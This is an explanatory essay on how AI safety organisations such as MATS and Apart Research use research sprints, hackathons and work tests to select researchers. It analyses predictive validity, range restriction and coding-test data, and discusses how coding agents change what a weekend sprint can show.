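# Hackathons and research sprints as a way to find AI safety researchers

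## Short contests, work tests and the terms used to judge them

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its organisations have few places, many applicants they don't know, and little time from the senior people who could tell a promising researcher from a weak one. Some use hackathons, contests in which small teams build something in a day or a weekend. A hackathon that produces a short research report, usually from a team working for two or three days, is a *research sprint*. Another method is the *work test*, a task resembling the job that each applicant does individually under the same conditions and that the employer or programme then scores. Some organisations offer people who do well in a sprint a place in a fellowship or even a job, so it matters whether doing well shows research ability or mostly speed, practice with the tools and presentation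 skill.

MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round, had 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 and made offers to 126 of them (5.7%), according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. A language model did the first screening and graded the written materials, which left 804 people for the mentors to consider. The mentors gave 519 of them a work test, an interview or a similar closer look, and ranked 189. A mentor who picks the wrong person loses most of a fellowship. Programmes also lose something when they turn away a good applicant, but they don't see that loss because they seldom learn what the people they rejected went on to do.

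### A sprint from announcement to prizes

Sprint organisers begin by choosing a theme and recruiting judges, mentors and sponsors. *How to organize a hackathon* (Nolte, Pe-Than and colleagues, 2020) suggests settling the goal and theme about four months ahead, because recruiting takes time. In practice, organisers manage with less. The Global South AI Safety Hackathon of June 2026 ran in 17 cities at once, and the organiser of its Bogotá site started six weeks before the event.

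Apart Research, which runs weekend sprints and supports some of the entrants afterwards, organised that hackathon with local groups. Electric Sheep and Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, the announcement for the Bengaluru site, invited safety researchers, software engineers, policy people, security specialists, students and anyone else working on AI and its effects in the region. Entrants would form a team, choose a specific problem within a track, and submit a PDF report on their work. The prize was $1,000.

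Many who sign up never come. AI Safety México, which ran two of the sites, had 106 registrations, 65 attendees and 19 finished projects. Gelves (2026) reports in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* that 179 people applied for roughly 40 spots, the organiser accepted about 60, and 33 arrived on the Friday. Teams had 48 hours to write four to eight pages, and twelve people in Bogotá were still finishing their reports at five in the morning. Some people arrive with a team and others find one on the first evening, which can go badly. Gelves had not published a list of participants, and one of the strongest participants dropped out partly because he could not tell whom to work with. In Mexico many entrants expected to ship a product, and mentors had to steer them towards a research question.

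For an April 2026 sprint, *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of more than 40 judges scoring each entry after the deadline on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity of presentation. The prizes totalled $6,000, and the top teams were to receive invitations to a fellowship.

Prizes don't always go to the highest-scoring entries, though. The Global South event had 216 scored entries and six winners' places, which the organisers divided by region: three for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa. According to Gelves's figures, the only entry from Da Nang scored in the top 5% worldwide but received neither a prize nor an honourable mention. Cape Town had an honourable mention but no entry in the top 5%. Someone assessing an application would therefore learn more from the scores than from the word "winner".

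### A work test

*Work Samples and Simulations*, from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), describes work samples as tasks identical or highly similar to those of the job, done in conditions as close to the workplace as the employer can manage. An applicant for an administrative post might transcribe an internal memo. OPM says such tests suit jobs where people should already have the skills on the first day, and may be inappropriate if the employer will teach those skills after hiring. Research fellowships exist partly to teach, so they have to test for something applicants need to have before they start.

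MATS tried to do this in 2026 with a test of *research taste*, meaning judgment about which questions and experiments are worth doing. Everyone who took it read the same hypothetical research direction and evaluated it in two parts. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took the test. MATS flagged 24 of them for misusing AI tools, and the rest received a score and a grade, from "exceeds expectations" down to "below expectations". Applicants to MATS first fill in a general form, which takes an hour or two, and MATS asks only those who get past it for work tests, coding tests and interviews. A work test that applicants do on their own computers, usually with a time limit of a few hours, is called a *take-home*.

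The two formats differ in the following ways.

| | Research sprint | Work test |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Usually a team | One applicant |
| The problem | The team chooses it, within a theme | The programme sets it, the same for all |
| Entry | Open to almost anyone who signs up | By invitation, after an earlier screen |
| The result | A place in a ranking, with prizes at the top | A grade against a standard, often with a pass mark |

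Real cases don't always fit these distinctions. The Bogotá site screened its applicants, one of its two winners worked alone, and a programme with more passes than places will end up ranking its work tests too. The most consistent difference is probably that a work test gives everyone the same task, while hackathon teams choose their own. A gap between two work test scores comes from the applicants or from luck, but a gap between two hackathon scores also depends on the tasks the teams chose. This may be a defect, or it may be what the programme wants if it is trying to see how people choose.

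### Finding, ranking and training people

A sprint can bring unknown people to a programme's attention. For that purpose, the ranking of the results hardly matters as long as the sprint attracts some good people the programme would never otherwise have met. The Bogotá event looks like a fair example, because only two of the 13 attendees who answered a survey beforehand had ever published work on AI safety.

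Using a contest to rank those people is more demanding. Apart Research describes its programme as a funnel in which the output of each stage decides who gets support at the next. This works only if the people whose entries rank near the top are more promising researchers than those in the middle.

A sprint can also train people. Nolte and colleagues give the example of Astro Hack Week, where participants first sit through tutorials on analysing astronomical data and then try open problems. The Mexican sites were similar. None of their participants had done AI safety research before, and the organisers ran a three-hour practice hackathon on the first day.

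Training entrants can make them harder to rank, because a mentor's help raises a team's score without showing how able the team is. Gelves believes that Bogotá was the only site with expert mentors on hand all weekend. It produced 11 of the 216 entries and took 4 of the 13 prizes and honourable mentions. But Bogotá had also picked its entrants from a much larger pool of applicants, so the mentoring may have contributed little to its success, and the results cannot separate the two effects. A sprint can teach entrants a great deal even if its results are a poor guide to their research ability.

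### The vocabulary of prediction

Personnel psychologists use a set of terms to describe how well a selection method works. A *selection signal* is anything a programme observes about a candidate and uses to predict later performance, such as a sprint prize or a test score.

The *criterion* is the later outcome that the programme wants to predict, such as a mentor's rating of a fellow after three months. Criteria are also imperfect. According to *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), supervisors' ratings are less accurate because they are affected by how much the supervisor likes a subordinate, what the supervisor expects of that person and whether the two share an ethnicity. MATS (2026) found a similar problem in its own records. Mentors score fellows on four separate qualities, but a single overall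 impression accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation in scores.

*Validity* is the correlation between the signal and the criterion, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 between applicants' coding test scores and their mentors' later ratings in three successive MATS cohorts, so the test's validity was about zero.

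*Reliability* is how closely a score would repeat with other judges, on another task or on another day. If two panels read the same 20 sprint reports and rank them very differently, the ranking has low reliability. Low reliability limits validity because, in classical test theory, the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a sprint score has a reliability of 0.5 and a mentor's rating has a reliability of 0.6, the highest possible observed validity is √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.55, even if the sprint measures exactly the right quality.

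The *base rate* is the share of all candidates who would succeed if the programme took everyone. *Dimensionality and predictive validity of the HAM-Nat*, a study of a science test for medical school admission, gives a base rate of 70.1%, the proportion of students expected to be successful after two years with no selection on the test. The *selection ratio* is the share of candidates the programme takes. For MATS in summer 2026, it was 126 out of 2,203, or 0.057.

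These two numbers determine how much a signal of a given validity can help. If the medical school took only the top quarter on the test, the expected success rate would rise from 70.1% to between 83% and 86%, depending on how the school scored the answers. A research fellowship may be in a very different position. Suppose one applicant in ten would do well, the programme takes one in twenty, and its signal has a validity of only 0.3. If signal scores and later performance both follow a bell curve, about a quarter of those taken will do well. That is two and a half times the rate from drawing lots, but about three in four of those taken still won't do well. People who disagree about whether weak signals are "useful" are often each focusing on only one of these facts.

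*AUC* ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen selected person scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. MATS combined its grades for research skills, technical execution and soft skills into one composite score. Its *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for applicants to the empirical track, which means that a randomly chosen applicant whom at least one mentor later ranked had an 82% chance of having a higher composite score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked.

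This kind of AUC measures agreement with a selection decision, which may itself be wrong. The coding test predicted admission to MATS with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78 in the three cohorts where its correlation with later ratings was near zero.

### Why studies of people already selected mislead

The composite's AUC falls from 0.82 to 0.68 when limited to applicants who reached the mentors. The higher figure is partly circular, because MATS used the composite to decide who reached the mentors, and applicants screened out at that stage could not be ranked. The lower figure is also flawed, because the screening had removed most low scorers, leaving a group more alike than applicants in general.

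That second problem is *range restriction*, the distortion that arises when someone computes a correlation only among people a programme has already selected. Suppose a signal has a validity of 0.5 among all applicants, again with bell curves for both qualities. Within the top tenth on that signal, the correlation is about 0.23. The signal is no worse, but it varies little within that group, while everything else that affects performance varies nearly as much as before.

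Range restriction of this simple kind pulls a correlation towards zero, but selecting people on the sum of two qualities can make the correlation between them negative. Suppose contest skill and job skill are unrelated among applicants, and each is spread evenly from 0 to 100. An employer who can see something of both hires everyone whose two skills add up to at least 150.

On a square chart with contest skill on one axis and job skill on the other, each running from 0 to 100, the people hired fill a triangle in the top right corner. Its two short sides are 50 long, so its area is 1,250 out of 10,000, and one applicant in eight is hired. People with a contest skill of 100 needed a job skill of at least 50, and those hired averaged 75. People with a contest skill of 60 needed at least 90, and those hired averaged 95. Among those hired, the average job skill at a given contest skill is 125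 minus half the contest skill, and the correlation between the two skills is exactly −0.5.

Contest stars are the weaker colleagues inside this company, but contest skill was unrelated to job skill among applicants, so an employer would gain nothing by marking people down for winning contests. Google's often-repeated finding that contest winners did worse in their jobs came from people it had already hired, so it could have the same explanation.

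The coding-test results at MATS are also distorted by selection, because mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, and reviewers in all three cohorts saw the coding scores when deciding whom to admit. A correlation near zero among fellows is therefore compatible with either a modest positive correlation among applicants or none. With 57 to 71 fellows in each cohort, chance alone could also move the correlation by about 0.25 in either direction. MATS treats the agreement across three cohorts as strong evidence for dropping the test from its scoring. The agreement makes a fluke less likely, but it doesn't correct for the selection that affects all three cohorts. To correct for that, a programme would have to admit some people regardless of their scores, or find out how the people it rejected did elsewhere. No published study appears to have followed both the winners and losers of a research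 sprint in this way.

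## Research ability, and how much of it a weekend can show

Without a study that follows sprint entrants over time, we have to start by comparing sprint work with research. A weekend result is informative to the extent that it requires the same abilities. Research requires at least seven: choosing a question, designing a test, implementing it, interpreting the results, writing them up, persisting for months, and working without supervision. A 48-hour report shows some of these quite well and others hardly at all.

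### What a reader can see in the report

Sprint teams pick their own questions, and a report can expose a poor choice, such as a question that a well-known paper has already answered. An excellent choice is much harder to recognise. Chris Olah points out in *Research Taste Exercises* that testing an idea often takes months, so researchers get feedback on their taste only a few times a year. Sprint judges have to score the idea before any of that feedback exists. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers comparing pairs of AI safety proposals reached an estimated 77% agreement, even after discussion and after the less confident judgments were dropped. The deadline also limits teams to questions they can answer by Sunday, and being good at finding those may not mean being good at choosing a year's work.

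It is easier to see how well a team designs a test. Suppose a team reports that a warning at the start of a prompt makes a language model more honest. A reader can check whether the team also tried an irrelevant passage of the same length, and whether any result would have counted against the claim. Two days is long enough to think of such a control, but usually too short to show how someone designs a new experiment after many others have failed in unexpected ways.

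Working code used to be decent evidence that its author could program. It is weaker evidence today because coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code with little supervision, can do most of the programming. Weekend projects also tend to start from an empty folder, so they don't show how someone copes with a large codebase that other people wrote.

The ability to interpret results is probably the most important one that a short report shows well. The report gives both the numbers and the claims, so a reader can see whether the claims go too far. Missing checks are harder to judge, because a team that ran its experiment only once may not have known to repeat it or may have run out of time.

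A reader can see all of the writing, but can't tell which team member did it or how much a language model helped. The four to eight pages may also have been finished at five in the morning, when anyone would write worse than usual.

A weekend doesn't show persistence. Staying up for two nights takes stamina, but research more often requires returning to a project weeks after it stopped being exciting. The best evidence would be what the team did with its project after the prizes, which judges can't see when they score it.

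A sprint shows a little about how well someone works without supervision. Teams have to decide for themselves what to do, and some get stuck. But the organisers supply a theme, a deadline, a format and often mentors, most of which an independent researcher has to manage without.

### Measuring judgment apart from code

Good experimental judgment is hard to separate from good coding in an ordinary report. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two in order to compare AI models with human experts, but an employer could in principle use the same method on applicants.

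The test-taker, a person or a model, describes an experiment in ordinary language. A coding agent, the same one for everybody, writes the code, runs it on a single graphics processor (GPU) and reports the numbers without offering advice. It isn't told whether a human or a model wrote the description. A separate monitor sends back any description so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions, or so detailed that it dictates the code. The test-taker reads the results and chooses the next experiment, repeating this until 40 hours of GPU time are used up or 120 hours have passed.

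Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret, but they published the instructions for one they didn't use. That task provides about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages, and the test-taker must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The text includes 1.2 billion tokens of German and only 12 million of Zulu, but each language counts equally in the score. So the test-taker has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text, how to filter out cookie notices and spam, and which of these problems to spend the next few hours of GPU time on.

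The main score is a ratio of computing time. Someone who needs 20 GPU hours to reach a result that took the best expert on that task 40 has a multiplier of 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and put at least two on each task. They paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts worked for a median of 67 hours, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

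For selecting people, the spread among the experts matters more than the models' scores. Jaffe and Sherburn describe it as large and plot a band for the middle of the group, but they don't publish individual results. A large spread among people with such good credentials might mean that the test measures something credentials miss, or it might come from luck or differences between the tasks. The 24 experts made 24 runs in all, so each seems to have done one task once, and we can't tell how similarly an expert would have scored on another. A model's multiplier often differed by orders of magnitude from one task to the next, which is a reason for caution about judging an expert by a single task, and one weekend project is a similarly small sample.

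They also found that cutting every run off at 5 GPU hours instead of 40 barely changed the ranking of the models (rank correlation 0.94), which is more encouraging for short tests. But those models ranged from GPT-4, with a multiplier of 0.03, to Opus 5.5, and most had six attempts at every task. Fellowship applicants are presumably much closer in ability, and they get one attempt.

*TasteVal* shows that a task of under two working weeks can measure some kinds of research judgment separately from implementation. Nobody has linked that measure to people's later research. Jaffe and Sherburn don't report how their experts' scores relate to the research those people did before or afterwards, and their purpose didn't require it. The test also doesn't involve choosing a problem, and it provides a quick, clean score that most research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models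 on four of the tasks, the models' multipliers fell by half or slightly more, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.

A test for applicants would have to restore some of this. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well AI agents propose small experiments, suggests giving an agent a fixed budget to divide among experiments it chooses, letting it revise the plan after the first results, and checking whether it spent the money on experiments that proved sound and valuable. Human researchers could do the same exercise for comparison. To learn whether the exercise predicts later research, someone would still have to check what those people had produced a year or two afterward.

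### What employers say they lack

At the end of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety about the people they needed. It calls the result a synthesis of impressions, and one person did all the interviews and analysis. MATS also chose the organisations and has a stake in the answers, because it supplies the kind of long, supervised fellowship that many interviewees praised. The answers are still useful because the interviewees make the hiring decisions.

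The interviewees described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. An organisation without spare supervisors can't take on someone who needs a lot of guidance, so it looks for people who can work independently. Research taste was "perhaps the most essential and elusive skill", and by this the interviewees meant finding promising directions, giving projects a sensible scope and setting priorities without constant help, which is more than *TasteVal* measures. For engineering, they wanted people who could find their way around large production codebases.

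When hiring, the interviewees relied most on having worked with the candidate themselves or knowing a trusted colleague who had. They thought this was much richer evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. A weekend report presumably counts for even less than a publication. General praise doesn't help much either. One complaint was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some organisations wanted fellowships to give each fellow a structured evaluation from the mentor, covering taste, speed, communication and independence.

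According to the interviews, technical teams currently have a strong preference for what MATS calls Iterators, researchers who quickly run experiments on an established agenda. This favours sprints, which imitate that work reasonably well. But most of the technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the execution. Sprints may therefore be best at finding the kind of researcher that employers expect to need less. The organisations' forecast deserves some caution, because MATS hasn't formally checked how well its similar 2024 report held up.

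Employers disagreed about how long to watch a candidate. Many found that a three-month fellowship project was too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Yet some organisations wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four to five times as many candidates. MATS Research calls this suggestion paradoxical.

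Both wishes can be reasonable, because screening more people can make up for knowing less about each. Suppose an organisation wants to hire one person and can watch either 10 candidates for three months or 40 for four weeks. If ability and trial ratings both follow bell curves, the top-rated candidate's expected ability, in standard deviations above the average, is the trial's validity multiplied by the expected top rating in a group of that size. The top rating averages 1.54 in a group of 10 and 2.16 in a group of 40, so the shorter trial does equally well if its validity is about 71% (1.54/2.16) of the longer one's. If three months of observation had a validity of 0.6, four weeks would need 0.43.

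That might be achievable for a question like "can this person work well with our team?", which is roughly what the organisations wanted to learn from the four weeks. It is much less likely for independence, which often doesn't show even in three months. The calculation also assumes that the extra 30 candidates are as good on average as the first 10, and they won't be if the organisation has already ranked its applicants.

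An alternative is to use a short trial to decide who gets a longer one. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies what happens inside AI models (interpretability), chooses his MATS fellows this way. Nanda's *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* asked applicants in 2025 to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice. According to the listing *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*, about 32 of them would go on to five paid weeks online, and about eight of those to twelve weeks in Berkeley. MATS's *Summer 2026* adds an extension of six months or more for some fellows. Under this arrangement, it is worse to be too strict early on than too generous, because an applicant who fails the 12-hour task never gets the chance to show independence, while a weak applicant who passes takes up only a few weeks of someone's attention.

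### Four entrants

A team might test the honesty warning and find no clear effect. Suppose the model gives false answers 21% of the time without the warning and 20% with it, over 600 answers each. The margin of error on the difference is about 4.6 percentage points, so the team can rule out a reduction of more than about six points. With 30 answers each, the margin would have been 20 points and the team would have learned almost nothing. Broken code can also produce a null result, so a careful team would show that its setup can detect a known effect. A report like this is good evidence of skill in design and interpretation, and of honesty. It may still lose to a striking result from a weaker experiment if the judges give a lot of weight to novelty and impact, so someone choosing fellows should read the report rather than rely on its rank.

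Another entrant spends the whole first day reading. The final report is thin, and the reading shows only in the choice of question and a paragraph on earlier work. The reading could be good judgment, if it saved the team from repeating someone else's experiment, or a way of putting off a decision. Jaffe and Sherburn paid for their experts' reading before the timed work began, and Nanda lets applicants do as much general learning as they like beforehand. In a sprint, reading uses up working time, which favours people who already know the literature, so a low score for this entrant is weak evidence about research ability.

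An entrant may arrive with a finished code base and spend the weekend running experiments on it. Their report will probably look better than the others, but comparing them is unfair unless the judges know what was built beforehand. If the entrant built the code alone over several months, though, that is evidence of persistence and of working without supervision, which a weekend could hardly provide. Organisers can ask to see the code's history, which matters more here than the entry's rank.

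The hardest entrant to judge is one who drops a bad idea at hour 30, with only 18 hours left for a hurried second project or an account of why the first one failed. In *TasteVal*, giving up on a poor experiment saves GPU time for a better one, and the human experts cancelled more than five experiments in an average run, compared with one or two for Opus 5.5. In a sprint, dropping an idea late on Saturday usually lowers the score, and a competitor who only wants to win may do better by polishing it. In a research job, continuing to work on a bad idea would waste months. But a sharper researcher might have seen the problem at hour 10. A ten-minute conversation with the entrant about what went wrong and when they first suspected it would reveal more than the report.

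### For and against

The best argument for sprints is that a finished report lets a stranger see how a person (or at least their team) reasons and check whether the reasoning is sound, whereas a CV mostly records what universities and earlier employers decided about that person. Employers may prefer to have worked with a candidate, but a newcomer in Da Nang or Bogotá can't offer that if nobody in the field has met them. The usual alternatives aren't strong either. In three cohorts, MATS found that applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Range restriction probably lowers those figures, while fitting several features to some sixty people tends to raise them. Nobody seems to have measured whether a weekend report would predict ratings better.

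The best argument against sprints is that the qualities employers most want take the longest to appear. Feedback on research taste takes months to arrive, and independence may still be unclear after three months, so a score given just after the weekend can contain very little information about either. The score could even mislead, because if the winners are people who habitually choose questions with quick, presentable answers, a programme that selects on rank will fill up with such people. Nobody has looked at whether this happens in AI safety, so there is no direct evidence either way.

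This argument rules out hiring straight from a sprint's ranking. Sprints can reach many more people than trials can, but a larger pool alone does little to make up for lower validity. By the same arithmetic as before, hiring the top person out of 200 sprint entrants would work as well as hiring the top person out of 10 in a three-month trial only if the sprint had a validity of at least 0.34, which is a lot to expect from one weekend. A much lower validity would still be useful if the sprint only decided which 10 of the 200 to invite to the trial. With a validity of just 0.2, those 10 would be about 0.4 standard deviations better on average than 10 people chosen at random.

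## Speed, practice with the tools and coding agents

Sprint scores reflect research ability, but also how fast people work and how well they already know the tools, both of which matter more under a weekend deadline.

### Speeded tests and power tests

In a *speeded test*, the questions are so easy that everyone would get them all right with enough time, so the score measures only how many a person finished. One example is crossing out every letter e on a printed page. In a *power test*, the questions are hard and there is ample time, so the score measures how difficult a problem someone can solve. Most real tests mix the two, and shortening the time limit makes a test more speeded even if the questions stay the same.

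Programming contests differ a lot in how much they reward speed. *Code for All* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known formats. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest, teams of three students share one computer and have five hours for eight or more problems. Every problem counts the same, and ties go to the team with less penalty time, which grows with the minutes taken and with wrong submissions. In the International Olympiad in Informatics, students work alone, have five hours for about three problems and can get partial credit. This format is closer to a power test. Scoring rules can also reward speed in a contest with plenty of time. Chen and colleagues ran a month-long hackathon in which early submissions earned up to 7 extra points, compared with a standard deviation of about 10 in the final scores.

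A research sprint falls between the two kinds of test. Its problems are hard, and teams get no bonus for finishing early. But few teams have time for everything they want to do, so a faster team can add a control or repeat the experiment on a second model, and judges will see the extra work as rigour. If research ability and working speed were unrelated and each accounted for half the variance in scores, the scores would correlate at 0.71 with research ability, even with perfect judges. If speed accounted for three quarters of the variance, the correlation would be 0.5.

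Someone could test how much sprint results depend on speed by giving the same people more time and checking whether their ranking changes, but nobody seems to have done this. The closest evidence is Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that AI models ranked almost the same with 5 GPU hours as with 40. That result concerns computing time, though, and AI models don't need an evening to learn an unfamiliar library, as a person might.

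Speed is also valuable in itself. Many of the employers MATS Research interviewed wanted people who run experiments quickly, and someone who finishes one more experiment a week will have done about fifty more after a year. But speed over the first 48 hours may depend mostly on preparation.

### What practice adds

Suppose two equally able people each have 20 working hours in a sprint and spend 6 of them writing. One is new to the tools and needs 9 hours to get access to a model, load a dataset and write code that scores the answers. The other did all this last month and needs 1 hour. That leaves the newcomer 5 hours for experiments and the other person 13, or 2.6 times as many. In a twelve-week fellowship of 480 hours, the same 8-hour head start would be less than 2% of the time.

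People bring other kinds of practice too. Someone who knows a library well will recognise its error messages, which is also useful in a job. People who have entered several sprints know how small a question has to be, when to stop experimenting and what judges tend to like, but much of that knowledge helps only in sprints.

The largest relevant dataset covers hackathons in general. For *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?* (2025), Falk, Chen and colleagues collected 193,353 projects from Devpost, a website where hackathon teams post their work, and narrowed them to 10,363 with code they could analyse. They then looked for what distinguished 619 "creative" projects, meaning those that won a prize and combined software packages in an unusual way.

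Wins were the strongest predictor among the entrants' own characteristics. With the other variables held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in wins per team member multiplied the odds that a project was in the creative group by about 2.5. Repeatedly entering with the same team multiplied the odds by 1.6. Entering many hackathons multiplied them by 0.46, but we should expect a figure below 1 even if practice helps, because when two people have the same number of wins, the one who has entered more contests has won less often.

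The figure for wins has a more serious problem because a person's wins probably include the one the model is meant to predict. Falk and colleagues took their data from Devpost at a single point in time and had no historical records. They raise a similar concern about followers, whom people may have gained after winning.

Their appendix has a simpler figure for winning alone, which correlates at 0.10 with how often team members had taken part before. Repeat participation therefore accounts for about 1% of the variation in winning. The data can't show what causes even this small association. People may improve with practice, those who do badly may stop coming, and able people may enjoy hackathons more. Also, most of the projects were software prototypes rather than research.

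About 26% of applicants to MATS for summer 2026 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. They did better than first-timers, but mostly by getting through the early stages, and the gap narrowed considerably among those who reached the mentors. This could be because people learn how to fill in the forms, or because those who apply again are mainly those who came close the first time.

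### A coding test in three MATS cohorts

The closest evidence from AI safety concerns a timed coding test from the company CodeSignal. The test rewards fast, practised coding, but unlike in a sprint, applicants take it alone and don't choose the problem. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant says that a few mentors asked for further written answers or a coding assessment, and that applicants could reuse a CodeSignal result from a recent application to Anthropic.

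The results come from 31 analyses of MATS dated 10 May 2026. The data, which include applicants' scores and mentors' private evaluations, evidently came from MATS, but the analyses have no named author and are on a website outside MATS's domain. MATS's own site confirms the general shape of the process, with standardised tests of research taste and technical implementation, but doesn't mention the analyses or their conclusions. The analyses read like internal working papers, and it's best to treat them that way.

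All three cohorts took the same test. MATS compared the scores first with who got in and then with how mentors rated the fellows.

| Cohort | Tested applicants who got in | AUC for admission (95% interval) | Fellows with a score and a rating | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 60 of 499 | 0.709 (0.634 to 0.778) | 57 | −0.106 |
| 8.0 | 72 of 894 | 0.703 (0.634 to 0.762) | 70 | −0.184 |
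| 9.0 | 117 of 924 | 0.783 (0.743 to 0.821) | 71 | +0.022 |

Applicants caught cheating were counted as scoring zero, which probably raises the AUCs a little. Even for research execution, where coding should help most, the correlations with ratings are near zero (−0.09, −0.08 and −0.04).

Mentors rated only the people who got in, but simple range restriction explains very little here. If the scores follow a bell curve, the AUCs imply that coding scores varied 87 to 94% as much among those admitted as among everyone tested. This narrower spread would reduce a validity of 0.30 only to between 0.26 and 0.28.

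Selection on several qualities at once could explain more, because applicants could make up for a weak coding score with something else, such as publications or obvious motivation. With bell curves throughout, the covariance between coding scores and ratings among fellows, in applicants' standard deviations, is

ρ − a × b × k

where ρ is the test's validity among all applicants, a is the correlation between the coding score and the overall judgment behind admission, b is the correlation between that judgment and later ratings, and k is about 0.82 when roughly a tenth of applicants get in. The AUCs imply that a was between 0.36 and 0.54. Nobody knows b, but 0.5 would be good for an admissions process.

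If b is 0.5, a validity of 0.15 to 0.22 among applicants would fall to zero among fellows, and a validity of 0.30 would shrink to between 0.10 and 0.18. The three observed correlations average about −0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.14. So the test could have had an undetected validity of 0.2 among applicants, but 0.3 is unlikely unless admissions predicted performance better than I have assumed.

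The ratings for mission alignment, a fellow's commitment to AI safety, suggest that such a trade-off happened. They correlated with coding scores at −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14, the lowest or joint lowest of the four qualities in every cohort. Strong coders may have got in with weaker motivation, whereas coding skill itself is unlikely to make people care less about AI safety.

*Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports a similar null result at a student group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The organisers had found no evidence in two years that their interview rankings worked. One autumn they ended up admitting everyone they had interviewed, so they could later check that group's scores without distortion from selection.

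One result from MATS's 2026 round favours the coding test. Fourteen applicants reached the mentors by a special route because their CodeSignal scores were in the top 10%. Five of them were ranked by at least one research stream (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared agenda), compared with none of the 14 regular entrants with the lowest composite scores. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* concludes that the special route added clear value.

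The two groups were very different, though. The special entrants had an average composite of 2.55, slightly above the 2.46 for everyone at that stage, while the low-scoring regular entrants averaged 0.06. A fairer comparison is with all applicants at that stage, 19% of whom were ranked by a stream. At that rate, a random group of 14 would include five or more ranked people about one time in ten. Being ranked also means only that a mentor wanted to work with someone, and people with high coding scores had tended to get picked in earlier cohorts too. Nobody had yet rated how these five performed.

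Among all 2026 applicants, the coding score added little to the composite. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that the coding score alone had an AUC of 0.606 for being ranked, and that adding it to the composite raised the AUC from 0.677 to 0.688, a gain that could easily be chance. The coding score also didn't clearly predict performance on a separate five-hour engineering task. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of 0.15 among 87 people, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.36.

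The analyses recommend dropping the CodeSignal score or giving it less weight. MATS still tests coding. It describes a coding assessment of three to five hours for its winter 2027 round, and advises applicants to practise coding challenges if a stream screens for code. A coding test can still be a reasonable minimum requirement, because the ratings are of people who had mostly met such a requirement and can't show how someone who can barely program would have done. But the ratings give a programme little reason to prefer the fastest of several competent coders, and probably little reason to prefer a sprint team whose main advantage is that it built more.

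### What coding agents change

Coding agents can cut the newcomer's nine hours of set-up to perhaps one or two. An agent can use the common libraries and write the code that queries a model and scores its answers, so typing fast and remembering function names matter much less than they did.

Chen and colleagues ran a hackathon in which entrants had to build a web application entirely with AI-generated code, without editing any of it by hand, and submit their full chat histories. The contest attracted 229 people, from complete beginners to software engineers, and produced 40 valid projects. Three judges gave each project up to 20 points for functionality, design, impact, prompt quality and code readability.

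Chen and colleagues describe three of the teams in detail: a beginner who had never programmed, one person with six months' experience, and a pair with three and four years. Before any bonus, they scored about 77, 86 and 89 out of 100. The beginner was less than 2 points behind the pair on functionality (16.3 against 18.0) but 5 points behind on impact (11.3 against 16.3). The beginner's project was a mood journal much like the one the organisers had demonstrated in a workshop. This fits the idea that agents narrow differences in how well people implement a project but not in how well they choose a problem. But these are three selected cases. The pair had also entered the hardest track, which required a database and an application ready for public use, so the gap in technical skill was probably larger than the gap in scores.

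Using agents also requires the new skill of directing them and checking their work. Take the team testing whether a warning makes a model more honest. Without the warning, the model answers all 600 questions and gets 126 wrong, or 21%. With it, the model refuses 180 questions and gets 88 of the other 420 wrong, also 21%. If the agent's scoring code divides by 600 in both cases, the error rate appears to fall from 21% to 15%, well outside the margin of error. The warning has made the model refuse more often, but its answers are no more accurate. A team that trusts the agent's summary will report a gain in accuracy that didn't happen. Reading fifty of the model's replies would reveal the refusals within minutes.

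This kind of checking is close to what researchers now do every day, which is a good reason to allow agents in a sprint. But it takes time and often doesn't show in the report. A team that skips it can run more experiments, and judges may not find the team's mistakes. Even though agents reduce the time spent typing, the time needed for checking may make results depend on speed as much as before.

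It is also hard to score how well someone directs an agent. Chen and colleagues gave a fifth of the marks for prompt quality. They describe the experienced pair's use of several AI tools as sophisticated, but the pair got 17.7 out of 20, slightly less than the complete beginner's 18.0. Clear prompts may be only a small part of the skill. The histories are probably more useful than the marks, because they show whether anyone questioned a suspicious result.

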